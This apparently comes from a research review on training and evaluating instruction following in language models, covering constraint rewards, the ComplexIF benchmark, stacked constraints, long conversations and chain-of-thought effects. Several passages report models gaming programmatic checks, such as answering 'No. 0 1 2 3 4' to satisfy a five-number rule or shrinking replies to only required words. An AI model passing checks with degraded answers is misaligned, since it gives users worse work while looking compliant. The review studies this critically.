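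Yoon and colleagues propose a reward called CALIF that needs no judge. It uses the starting model to estimate how likely a response would be if the request had no constraints. A list of keywords, for example, is a very unlikely reply to a question about flower prices. In the smallest Qwen3 model without thinking, IF-RLVR lowered the typical probability of a token, measured this way, from about 22% to 0.3%. CALIF adds a small bonus when a response meets at least one constraint and its likelihood falls between those of two answers from the starting model, one to the full prompt and one to the request alone. Above that range, the reward drops to zero. This limit is necessary because a model rewarded simply for likely text learned to write long, repetitive responses.

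With CALIF, average quality stayed at 4.6 while the IFBench score rose to 34.6%, so the models kept a little over 40% of IF-RLVR's gain. A stronger KL penalty did worse. In the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised compliance by less than one point.

These findings also affect how to interpret the high IFBench scores of current commercial models. Among the frontier models Yoon and colleagues tested, those that complied most often tended to lose the most quality when a constraint was added. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request was rated 9.33 out of 10 for quality without constraints. When the answer had to include exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but was rated 2 for quality.

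### Rewarding what programs cannot check

Another way to protect the answer is to reward the model for meeting a wider range of requirements, as Peng and colleagues did in June 2025 with VerIF. Programs check constraints on length, format and keywords, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checks the rest, such as style and content. Each check returns 1 only if the response meets all the constraints it covers, and the reward is the average of the two. A response of the right length in the wrong tone would therefore earn 0.5.

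The training set has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, about 78% of which need checking by the judge. To avoid impossible combinations of constraints, the researchers started from existing responses and had a model write constraints that those responses already met.

VerIF raised the SFT version of Tülu 3 from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval, above the 79.7% that the finished Tülu 3 scored in the same tests. The training data was all in English and single-turn, but the model also improved in the third turn of multilingual conversations, from 40.3% to 54.0%, and at following system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. It improved on most IFEval types missing from the training data too. Peng and colleagues did not test it on the 58 constraints of Pyatkin's IFBench, so it is hard to compare this carry-over with IF-RLVR's. (The "IFBench" in their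 paper is a different benchmark with the same name, used to test judges.)

Without the judge, training reached only 74.7% on IFEval, but that run also left out every constraint that a program couldn't check, so the model had far less to learn from. When the judge checked everything, including word counts, the score was 81.7%, 3 points below the full method. The judge's quality mattered more than its size, since replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model without built-in reasoning, lowered the score to 76.9%. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) also trained a model without any program checks, using generated checklists and an LLM judge, and the model's IFEval and mathematics scores both rose substantially.

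VerIF did not seem to cause the loss of quality seen with IF-RLVR. On AlpacaEval, the SFT version of Tülu 3 rose from 7.9% to 22.0%, but it had not yet been through preference training and had much more room to improve. The other model in the study, a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, fell slightly, from 16.6% to 15.5%. A better test would apply VerIF to the DPO version of Tülu 3, which lost 12 points on AlpacaEval when trained with IF-RLVR.

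Goldstein and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward more directly. Training Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain raised its IFBench score from 27.0% to 43.0%, but after 180 steps the median response had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5, and some responses consisted only of the required words. Scores on ComplexBench and AdvancedIF, which also cover content, fell by 1 to 2 points. The researchers then trained the same model on their own data, LIFT-Train, where most of the reward comes from judged content requirements. Its responses did not collapse in this way, and it improved by 40 points on their matching benchmark, but it gained less than one point on each of IFBench, ComplexBench and AdvancedIF.

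### Training models to reason about constraints

Training a model to follow constraints on its final answers can also improve compliance in its reasoning. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on IFTrain and tested it on mathematics problems with added constraints. Compliance rose from 25.0% to 43.1% when the constraints covered the whole response, and from 23.9% to 39.1% when they covered only the reasoning trace. The share of responses that were both correct and compliant rose less, from 9.4% to 14.8% for whole-response constraints and from 10.9% to 17.1% for reasoning-only constraints.

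In separate runs, the same kind of training made the model more likely to open with an answer than with a derivation. It then solved fewer competition problems, even with 32 attempts at each. Forcing it to begin with step-by-step reasoning recovered some of the loss, so the training had changed the model's approach without erasing its ability. Wei and colleagues ran each setup only once, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

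Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, tried to train models to work out what the constraints require before answering. Their GRPO reward gives +1 for keeping reasoning and answer in separate marked sections and −1 otherwise. The answer scores +2 if it meets every applicable constraint, partial credit if it meets some, and −2 if it meets none. Only applicable constraints count because many of the prompts include conditional ones, like those in ComplexBench. Programs check the countable constraints and a judge checks the rest.

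To skip prompts where reasoning doesn't seem to help, the method also samples responses with the reasoning left empty. It keeps a prompt whenever the best response with reasoning scores at least as well as the worst one without. This is much weaker than the guarantee the paper describes, that every retained piece of reasoning improves compliance. The model also imitates responses from DeepSeek R1, which is meant to keep its writing coherent while it learns to satisfy the constraints.

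Small models improved most. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 50.6% to 62.4% on average across seven instruction-following benchmarks, although its IFEval score did not improve. The 7B version rose only from 72.6% to 73.4%, and training it on mathematics problems alone gave an average of 72.1%.

All six models that Qin, Li and colleagues tested on IFBench improved, by between 1.3 and 6.3 points on an average of the strict and loose pass rates. The researchers contrast this with Tülu 3, whose score they say fell after reinforcement learning, but the table in Pyatkin and colleagues shows it rising from 25.5% to 28.9%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained only 1.3 points, compared with 14.6 from IF-RLVR. IF-RLVR used several times as many constrained prompts, and its training constraints were much closer to those in the test. Some of its larger gain may also come from responses that met the constraint but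 gave a worse answer.

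## ComplexIF: several constraints in one conversation

IFBench's single-turn prompts give all their constraints at once, but in real conversations users often add requirements and expect the earlier ones to stay in force. Xu and colleagues published ComplexIF in November 2026 to measure how well models handle this. The constraints in its programmatic half come from IFBench, so newer models may have been trained on them, but the combinations and conversations are new.

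### Building a task

Each task starts with a request from an older benchmark. A language model strips out any formatting requirements, which leaves a bare topic such as a poem about nature and love. Another model, playing the user, plans four to ten messages that ask only for content on that topic. Software then draws one to three constraints from 54 of IFBench's 58 types. The first goes into the opening message and any others into later ones. A model rewords each constraint to sound natural, and a program discards the task if the rewording changed a number or a quoted phrase.

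Next, a strong model (GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6) writes the assistant's replies. It gets up to eight attempts at answering the last user message, and the task is kept only if at least one attempt meets every constraint. Models tested later receive the whole conversation, including the strong model's earlier replies, and write only the final response.

In one task, the user first asks for a poem with the words "land", "river" and "forest" in quotation marks, each followed by an unquoted explanation. In the third message, the user adds that each new sentence must start with the last word of the previous one. In the fourth and last message, the user only asks for a more timeless and elegant version, so the model has to apply both rules without a reminder. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and started the next with "Sea-light", which failed the check. Gemini 3.1 Pro met both constraints.

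The filter guarantees that a task is possible, but it can still be very hard. A task that a model has a 10% chance of completing on each try would pass the filter 57% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup>). The researchers then trimmed the surviving tasks to balance the types of constraint and the lengths of conversation. This left 1,245 tasks, of which 573 have one constraint, 457 two and 215 three.

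### Results for 14 models

The table shows the all-constraints pass rate for eight of the models and the average for all 14. The fifth column gives the pass rate expected for three constraints if passing each one were independent of passing the others, which is the cube of the one-constraint rate.

| Model | One constraint | Two | Three | Three, if independent | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
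| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 20.9% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 32.4% | 22.8% | 8.7% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 6.7% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 23.9% | 13.5% | 5.8% | 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5% | 19.5% | 10.2% | 5.3% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.2% | 17.5% | 11.2% | 2.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.5% | 14.4% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 18.2% |
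| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 0.4% | 11.9% |
| Average of all 14 | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 25.1% |

Even the best model met every constraint on fewer than half the tasks. Combining constraints is only part of the difficulty, since the average model failed two thirds of the tasks that had just one. Some types of constraint were too hard for nearly every model. One requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences start with the letters A to Z in order. The Claude and open-weight models failed it in all 369 attempts, while the two Gemini models succeeded in 6 of 62.

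These scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 perform, because Xu and colleagues did not test them. The only OpenAI model they scored was the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. The comparison between commercial and open-weight models is also uneven, because the commercial models ran with thinking on and all the open-weight models except GPT-OSS ran with it off. With thinking on, Qwen3.5 27B scored 37.6%, which would put it second in the table, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash and every Claude model.

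Claude Opus 4.6 helped to build the test and was also tested on it. This can't have affected scores on the programmatic tasks much, because it built only 235 of the 1,245. Nearly all models scored higher on those 235, but by at most 12 points, which would add about 2 points to an overall score. The commercial models also lost points because their providers returned an empty response about 4% of the time, sometimes because a filter blocked the prompt, and each empty response counts as a failure.

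### Semantic requirements and the choice of judge

The other half of ComplexIF has 1,471 tasks, which typically have six requirements each, such as for tone, persona and scope. Programs check about a fifth of the requirements and LLM judges check the rest. In one task, the system prompt describes a social media adviser whose knowledge ends in early 2023 and who must admit this when asked about later trends. When asked what was popular in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro confidently described the platform's current state.

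Models met 90.6% of these requirements on average, compared with 37.5% of the IFBench constraints. Their all-constraints pass rates ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. Its role in the test is a bigger concern here because it wrote all the tasks and the earlier replies, supplied the responses for the filter, and was one of the three judges. It led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.0 points when it was the judge, and by 1.6 points when GPT-5.5 judged the same responses.

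The differences of 5 to 9 points between judges were mostly in the same direction. As judges, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1% of tasks on average, GPT-OSS 120B 64.3% and GPT-5.5 61.2%. Some of Claude Opus 4.6's leniency may come from a small bias towards Claude models. It scored the three Claude models 8.3 points higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the other eleven models 6.6 points higher.

The judges' verdicts on individual requirements were less reliable than their high rate of agreement suggests. Two judges agreed on 93% to 95% of the requirements they graded, but each judge passed about 90% of them, so they would have agreed on about 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64.

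LLM judges can be much further off on constraints that a program could check. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Harada and colleagues gave models ten IFEval constraints at once. An LLM judge rated 65.7% of responses fully compliant, while a program rated 21.3% fully compliant.

### What each added constraint costs

Most models' pass rates fell by about two-thirds when a task had three constraints instead of one, while the two Gemini models' rates fell by about half. A two-thirds drop takes a model from 41% to roughly 14%. If the model met each constraint independently, its pass rate would fall to 0.41<sup>3</sup>, or 7%.

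Xu and colleagues found that all 14 models met all their constraints together more often than independence would predict, by an average of 3 points with two constraints and 6 points with three. They attribute this to shared difficulty, where some tasks make every constraint hard to meet. Suppose a model meets each constraint 65% of the time on half the tasks and 17% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 41%, but it meets all three on 27% of the easier tasks and 0.5% of the harder ones, or 14% overall. Shared difficulty could therefore explain the whole gap.

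The filter probably contributes too, because it removes sets of constraints that clash. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, show how often constraints clash without such a filter. Of the 231 possible pairs among their 22 constraints, 15 were logically impossible to satisfy. Most of these included a requirement to answer in JSON, a strict data format that rules out markdown headings, for example. At that rate, about one in six random sets of three constraints would contain an impossible pair. Every model would fail those sets, so removing them raises the pass rate for three constraints but not for one.

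ComplexIF's filter may also hide whether adding constraints makes each one harder to meet. The average per-constraint pass rate was 33.4% with one constraint, 40.1% with two and 37.6% with three, and Xu and colleagues conclude that adding constraints does not make each one harder. But a task with three constraints was kept only if a strong model met all three in one response, which favours easier constraints.

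*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) did find such an effect in an experiment without that kind of filter. It gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints in a single message. Software removed impossible sets of constraints, but a model did not have to solve a set for it to be included. The per-constraint pass rate fell by about 8% of its value with each added constraint, from 72% with one constraint to 61% with three and 41% with eight. Researchers could test for the effect in ComplexIF by deleting two constraints from its three-constraint tasks and checking whether models meet the remaining one more often.

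Vasileva also measured how strongly failures correlate. The average correlation between two constraints was only 0.067, where 0 means independence. The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the response. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that refers to that number. In ComplexIF, an excess of 3 points at two constraints implies a correlation of roughly 0.13. In both studies, then, failures cluster a little, but most of the fall in the all-constraints rate comes from multiplying the pass rates of the individual constraints.

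### Longer lists

ComplexIF stops at three constraints, but other experiments test many more. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 15 models in Vasileva's test, met every constraint in fewer than half of its responses once there were seven constraints. Twelve of the models fell below half at three constraints or fewer. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules at once, and by 80 rules none of them produced a response that followed every rule.

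The per-constraint rate falls more slowly, at a speed that depends on the constraints. On Anand and Chattaraj's unfiltered lists, it dropped from 96% with one constraint to 60% with 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 20% for GPT-5-mini. Part of that drop was unavoidable because long random lists usually contain contradictions. The rate fell much more slowly on IFScale, which Kutomanov describes as asking for a business report containing up to 500 given words. The best of the 20 models tested still included 68% of the words when given all 500. Required words rarely conflict, and a model doesn't need to keep track of each one after using it. Vasileva's results fit this explanation. Models met a required-word constraint 98% of the time when it was alone and 80% on average over all list lengths, while the rate for an exact number of sentences fell from 100% to 54%.

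In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models follow lists of one to 20 constraints on more practical writing. Their benchmark, MOSAIC, has 4,000 prompts for texts such as marketing emails and internal memos, with constraints on things like paragraph length, tone and unsupported claims. Nearly all of the seven models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, met a noticeably smaller share of the constraints once a prompt had more than 15. Between seven and 15 constraints, the share fluctuated, probably because the mix of constraints mattered more than the number. Some constraints worked against each other. For instance, models were less likely to hit a target for easy reading when they had to include given keywords.

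### The order of the constraints

MOSAIC also tested whether a constraint's place in the list matters. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on late ones.

The preference for early constraints may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Purpura and colleagues score each position using every prompt that has at least that many constraints. The score for the first position therefore uses all 4,000 prompts, but the score for the 20th uses only the 200 or so with 20 constraints, where models do worse anyway. This would make late positions look worse even if order had no effect. It can't explain why Gemini and Claude did better on late constraints, so the evidence for their preference is stronger.

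Newer evidence suggests that order matters little, at least in lists of moderate length. Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every prompt and found almost no relationship between position and compliance, with an average absolute correlation of 0.029. The earlier *Order Matters* (2025) found that models do better when the hardest constraints come first, but that result concerns difficulty as well as position. Position may matter more in very long lists. In IFScale, when the list had 150 to 200 words, models missed late words noticeably more often than early ones. Eliav found that putting 160 rules in the system prompt instead of the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth. Cutting constraints would probably improve compliance more than rearranging them.

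### Long conversations and early constraints

ComplexIF found no sign that models meet constraints less often as a conversation gets longer. Between four and ten user turns, the average pass rate rose by 0.53 points per extra turn, with a standard error of 0.46. Over all six extra turns, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 9, so a large decline is unlikely. Models also met constraints from the opening message as often as recent ones. The design can't fully separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of a constraint's age, because the first constraint is always as old as the conversation.

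Accuracy did fall in *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations. Its constraints come from real chats and include "Don't use any pronouns" and "Include rhymes". An LLM judge scores every turn. The table shows how many points accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

| Constraints in force | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
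| One throughout | 26 | 10.5 |
| Three throughout | 38 | 24 |
| One at first, then a second and a third at ten-turn intervals | 65 | 40 |

The last row exaggerates the effect of time, because those conversations start with one constraint and end with three. In the first two rows, the number of constraints stays constant and accuracy still shows a large decline. Constraints do seem harder to follow when they are added gradually than when they are stated together. Once all three were in force, average accuracy was lower than in conversations that started with three.

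Conversation length accounts for part of the difference between the two benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the strongest model in SEQUOR, lost 10.5 points over 49 turns with one constraint. At a steady rate, that would be about 1.3 points over six turns, a drop that could easily go undetected in ComplexIF. The average model would lose about 3 points, slightly more than is consistent with ComplexIF's results.

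But accuracy in SEQUOR also fell over short stretches. When the user replaced the constraint every ten turns, accuracy returned to its initial level and then dropped again before the next replacement, often faster than at the start. This is probably because models in SEQUOR see their own earlier replies, so a model that forgets to rhyme once may copy that mistake in its next reply. In ComplexIF, the earlier replies come from GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, and those in the poem task follow the rules, so the model has correct examples to copy. Researchers could test this explanation by giving SEQUOR's models a history of replies that follow the constraint. SEQUOR also tested different models, including several small and older ones.

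Forgetting is probably not the main problem when a conversation is fairly short. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models one lasting constraint and tested them at several points in a conversation. Between turns 3 and 12, the share of responses that both answered the request and met the constraint fell only from 90.9% to 90.0%. For each test, they also made a copy of the conversation and asked the model to state the constraint. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state it.

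Most of those failures came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored only 62.4% although it leads ComplexIF's programmatic tasks. The two results don't necessarily conflict, given the 125 tests per model and such different constraints, but they are a reason not to treat either ranking as general.

Reminders helped older models considerably. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 benchmark in which users add up to six requirements during a conversation about images. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share that models met by 22.3 percentage points.

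### More reasoning, better compliance

Xu and colleagues also varied how much three open-weight models reasoned before answering. They kept the programmatic tasks the same and counted every output token, including the reasoning.

| Model | Setting | All-constraints pass rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | Thinking off | 16.0% | about 700 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Thinking on | 28.0% | 5,300–6,100 |
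| Qwen3.5 27B | Thinking off | 22.3% | about 700 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Thinking on | 37.6% | 5,300–6,100 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Low effort | 12.7% | 767 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Medium effort | 16.5% | 1,217 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | High effort | 23.1% | 4,088 |

Reasoning raised the scores of all three models by 10 to 15 points. With 1,245 tasks, the standard error of each score is little more than a point, so these gains are not due to chance. Reasoning also helped more than size did, since moving from the 4B to the 27B version of Qwen3.5 with reasoning off added only 7 points. Reasoning made the Qwen models write seven to nine times as much text, and GPT-OSS five times as much.

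The Qwen result depends on the sampling settings. When Qwen3.5 9B always picked the most likely next token, thinking sent it into repetition loops on 73% of the tasks, and it ran out of space before answering. With the developer's recommended settings, this happened on only 2%. Under the first setup alone, thinking would have appeared to badly harm compliance.

Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan its response around the constraints and check it before answering. Vasileva's experiments cast some doubt on the role of planning, because telling three models to plan before writing did not increase the number of constraints they could handle. Having them check and revise a finished response helped two of the three somewhat. Many IFBench constraints are easy to check in a draft but hard to plan for, such as the rule that each sentence must start with the previous one's last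 word, so checking may explain more of the gain than planning does.

MOSAIC seems to show the opposite, because compliance beyond 15 constraints fell more steeply for its reasoning models, Qwen3 8B and a small version of DeepSeek R1. But it compared different models, and these two were small and ran in a compressed form. ComplexIF is much better evidence about the effect of reasoning on tasks with up to three constraints, because it changed the reasoning setting within the same model.

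## Asking models to think step by step before a constrained answer

In May 2025, *When Thinking Fails*, by Xiaomin Li and colleagues, reported that nearly every model tested followed constraints less well when prompted to think step by step first. The result was surprising because chain-of-thought prompting helps with mathematics and other tasks that seem much harder than leaving out commas. The models dated from late 2023 to early 2025, so the result describes that generation, but it led other researchers to ask when reasoning helps and when it hurts.

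Li and colleagues took prompts from IFEval and an English translation of ComplexBench and had each model answer them twice. The first time, the model received only the request. The second time, it received the request inside a longer prompt, with instructions to think carefully about the constraints, write its thinking after "THINK:" and give its official answer after "ANSWER:". They scored the share of constraints met, using the loose version of IFEval's checks, and ran every model at temperature 0, so it always picked the most likely next token.

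### Scores with and without reasoning

With reasoning, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval, where the average fell from 65.2% to 59.6%, and every model did worse on ComplexBench. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | IFEval, no reasoning | IFEval, reasoning | ComplexBench, no reasoning | ComplexBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 67.0% |
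| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.6% | 76.9% | 66.5% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0% | 40.7% | 36.0% | 26.0% |

If reasoning made no difference, the chance that at least 13 of 14 models would do worse is 15 in 16,384, or about 0.1%. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the models answered the same prompts and several belong to the same family. Still, the overall decline is clearly real. The changes for individual models are less certain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss of 0.4 points on IFEval is about two of 541 prompts, and Mixtral's gain of 3.4 points may also be chance, especially since it lost 2.1 points on ComplexBench. The version of *When Thinking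 Fails* published at the NeurIPS conference later that year covered more than 20 models and reached the same conclusion.

It is harder to tell how much of the decline comes from the reasoning itself, because the second prompt also changed the format. The model had to handle an instruction inside an instruction and put its answer after the label "ANSWER:". Some IFEval constraints clash with this format. For example, a model told to write only in lower case must also write "ANSWER:", and a model told to repeat the request has to work out which text counts as the request. A better control would have kept the longer prompt and the label but left out the thinking. Llama 3 8B reasoned on both benchmarks but lost 16 points on IFEval and only 1 on ComplexBench, which makes reasoning alone a less convincing explanation.

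Some of the scores without reasoning also look too low. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed 80.6% of the constraints in IFEval, compared with 63.6% here, and that a 7B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed 71.6%, compared with 30.9% here. Differences this large probably come from how the researchers ran the models or extracted the answers. Temperature 0 may be one cause, since it made a newer Qwen model get stuck in repetition loops on most ComplexIF tasks. The results for Claude, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 are therefore more trustworthy than those for the small Qwen models.

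Li and colleagues also tested built-in thinking by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-V3 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Compliance fell in both comparisons, but these two models lost little from either built-in or prompted reasoning. Claude's IFEval score fell from 90.6% to 90.2% with thinking mode on, and it also scored 90.2% with prompted reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 lost less than a point with prompted reasoning. These results therefore don't show that built-in thinking reduces compliance less than prompted reasoning does.

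The researchers acknowledge that these comparisons are also less controlled than those with prompting, because a reasoning model may have had extra training. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 differ in their weights as well as in whether they reason, so extra training could have changed R1's compliance even if reasoning had no effect. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) later avoided this problem by switching thinking on and off in the same weights.

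### Four patterns in the responses

Li and colleagues read the responses to all 541 IFEval prompts and more than 1,000 ComplexBench prompts to find out what reasoning changed, focusing on cases where it affected whether the response met a constraint. They describe two patterns in which reasoning helped and two in which it hurt, and illustrate each with a pair of responses from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

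Reasoning helped with constraints on format and structure, such as writing valid JSON or putting quotation marks around the whole response. In one example, the user asked the model to repeat the request and then suggest a name for a fashion company in double angle brackets. The model didn't repeat the request when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning it did, and then suggested "Thread".

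**Reasoning helped with exact wording**, particularly where a constraint goes against normal writing habits, such as using the letter q six times or exactly 15 capitalised words. One user asked for a cover letter with nothing after a given phone number. The model put a full stop after the number when it answered directly, but left it out after reasoning that the number had to be the last text.

**Reasoning made the model worse at following constraints when it focused on content over simple rules.** The model exceeded word limits, used capitals when the response had to be lower-case, or added text after a required ending. In one example, the prompt asked for a hotel-booking advertisement without commas and required the model to repeat the request first. With reasoning, the model copied one more sentence of the request than it had without reasoning, and that sentence contained a comma.

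**Reasoning hurt when it added helpful material that broke a constraint.** In one example, the user asked for a haiku about a yacht, in Italian, with at least four n's and no commas. The poem the model wrote after reasoning meets all of these constraints, but the researchers marked it as breaking the comma rule because the reasoning contained commas.

The two examples of harm are weak. In the advertisement, the model's reasoning included the rule against commas, so the model had not lost track of it. The request was also close to contradictory, since it required an exact copy of text that contained a comma. The haiku should have passed, because Li and colleagues say they scored only the answer. If the checker had also read the English reasoning, the response should probably have failed the Italian-only constraint too, but it passed. A scoring error of this kind would make reasoning look more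 harmful than it is, though one example can't show how common such errors were.

Repeating the request and stopping after a required ending each appear among both the successes and the failures. Reasoning seems to make a model reconsider its whole response, which can lead it to satisfy one constraint and break another. The type of constraint alone would therefore be a poor guide to whether a model should reason.

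### Measuring attention to the constraint

Li and colleagues suspected that reasoning draws a model's attention away from the constraints. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, each new token depends on a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens. The weights are called attention, and they add up to 1. Several sets of weights, called heads, operate in parallel in each of the network's layers. The researchers measured constraint attention in four steps:

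1. Mark the tokens in the prompt that state a constraint, such as "no commas". Call this set C.
2. For each token t of the answer, take the attention that layer l pays to each earlier token j and average it over the heads. Call the result a<sub>j</sub>(l,t).
3. Average over the constraint's tokens, and then over the set A of tokens in the answer: β(l) = (1/|A|) Σ<sub>t∈A</sub> (1/|C|) Σ<sub>j∈C</sub> a<sub>j</sub>(l,t)
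4. Do this for the response without reasoning and the response with it, and subtract: drop(l) = β<sub>direct</sub>(l) − β<sub>reasoning</sub>(l)

Suppose the two tokens of "no commas" receive average weights of 0.03 and 0.01 while the model writes a direct answer. Then β is 0.02. If they receive 0.012 and 0.004 after reasoning, β is 0.008 and the drop is 0.012. Step 3 leaves out the tokens of the reasoning itself, so the measure compares only the weights while the model writes each answer.

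The main results come from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that met only 36% of IFEval's constraints without reasoning. Attention to the constraints was lower after reasoning in most cases. The average drop was larger when reasoning reduced compliance than when it improved compliance, particularly in the early and middle layers. When reasoning helped, attention to the constraints often rose again as the model began its answer. Llama 3.2 1B showed a similar difference.

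Some drop in attention to the constraint is almost inevitable, because attention weights add up to 1 and reasoning gives the model more text to attend to. If a model spreads its attention evenly over a 50-token prompt and everything it has written so far, each token receives 1/100 of the attention after 50 tokens of a direct answer. If 200 tokens of reasoning come before the answer, each token receives 1/300 at the same point. Attention to the constraint is then two thirds lower, even though the model still attends to every token equally. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, analyses this dilution and warns that attention weights alone are a misleading guide to how much information reaches the model's output. Some tokens attract a lot of attention but contribute little information about the prompt.

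Dilution alone doesn't explain why attention dropped more when reasoning hurt. Lower attention may have caused those failures, but causation could also run the other way, since a model that complies by copying the request has to attend to those tokens. Or some prompts may be confusing in a way that both lowers attention and leads to mistakes.

More attention to the constraints doesn't always go with success, either. Qi and colleagues took problems that a model had already solved and added five constraints that its own solution met. The model should have been able to solve them again, but even Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 91.4% of the time on average. Attention to the constraints was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones. The failed attempts gave wrong solutions rather than breaking constraints, so the two findings are compatible. But the failures show that attention to a constraint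 can be high because the model is struggling with it.

To establish the cause, researchers would have to change the attention and see whether compliance changes. Other work suggests this is feasible. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses methods that improve instruction following by increasing attention to the instruction, and Xiang found that a mild increase improved compliance but also made models echo the instruction. Neither result shows that lost attention explains the harm from reasoning. To test that, an experimenter could let a model reason, then restore its attention to the constraint to the level it has when the model answers directly. The explanation would be much more convincing if compliance recovered and the same boost to other parts of the prompt had no effect.

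### Four remedies

Li and colleagues tested four ways to reduce the harm:

- **Worked examples.** The prompt includes four examples for IFEval or three for ComplexBench, each with brief reasoning and a corrected answer. The researchers based them on failures they had found by hand.
- **Self-reflection.** The model reasons and answers, then receives its own reasoning and answer in a second prompt. It states whether the answer meets every constraint and revises it if not.
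- **Letting the model choose.** The model sees the request and says yes or no to whether reasoning would help, then answers accordingly.
- **A trained classifier.** A separate model makes that choice. For each model under test, the researchers trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the prompts to predict whether reasoning would raise the score, and tested it on the other half.

The table gives IFEval scores for seven models and the average for all 14.

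| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Worked examples | Self-reflection | Model chooses | Classifier chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 87.4% | 87.6% | 81.9% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 44.5% | 84.3% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 36.8% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 69.7% |
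| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 63.4% | 74.3% | 59.7% | 68.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 32.0% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0% | 40.7% | 13.1% | 34.9% | 45.7% | 47.5% |
| Average of 14 | 65.2% | 59.6% | 51.2% | 63.7% | 58.9% | 64.5% |

On average, none of the remedies did better than not asking for reasoning. Li and colleagues mostly compare the remedies with reasoning alone, which makes them look more useful than they are to someone who can leave out the step-by-step instruction.

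Worked examples raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 8 points but lowered the scores of the four Llama models by 22 to 33 points each. The researchers attribute the drops to having few examples, drawn from only certain models' outputs. Those limits could explain why the examples didn't help, but they hardly explain such large drops. The Llama models may have continued the pattern of the examples instead of answering the new request, or used a format that the scoring program couldn't read.

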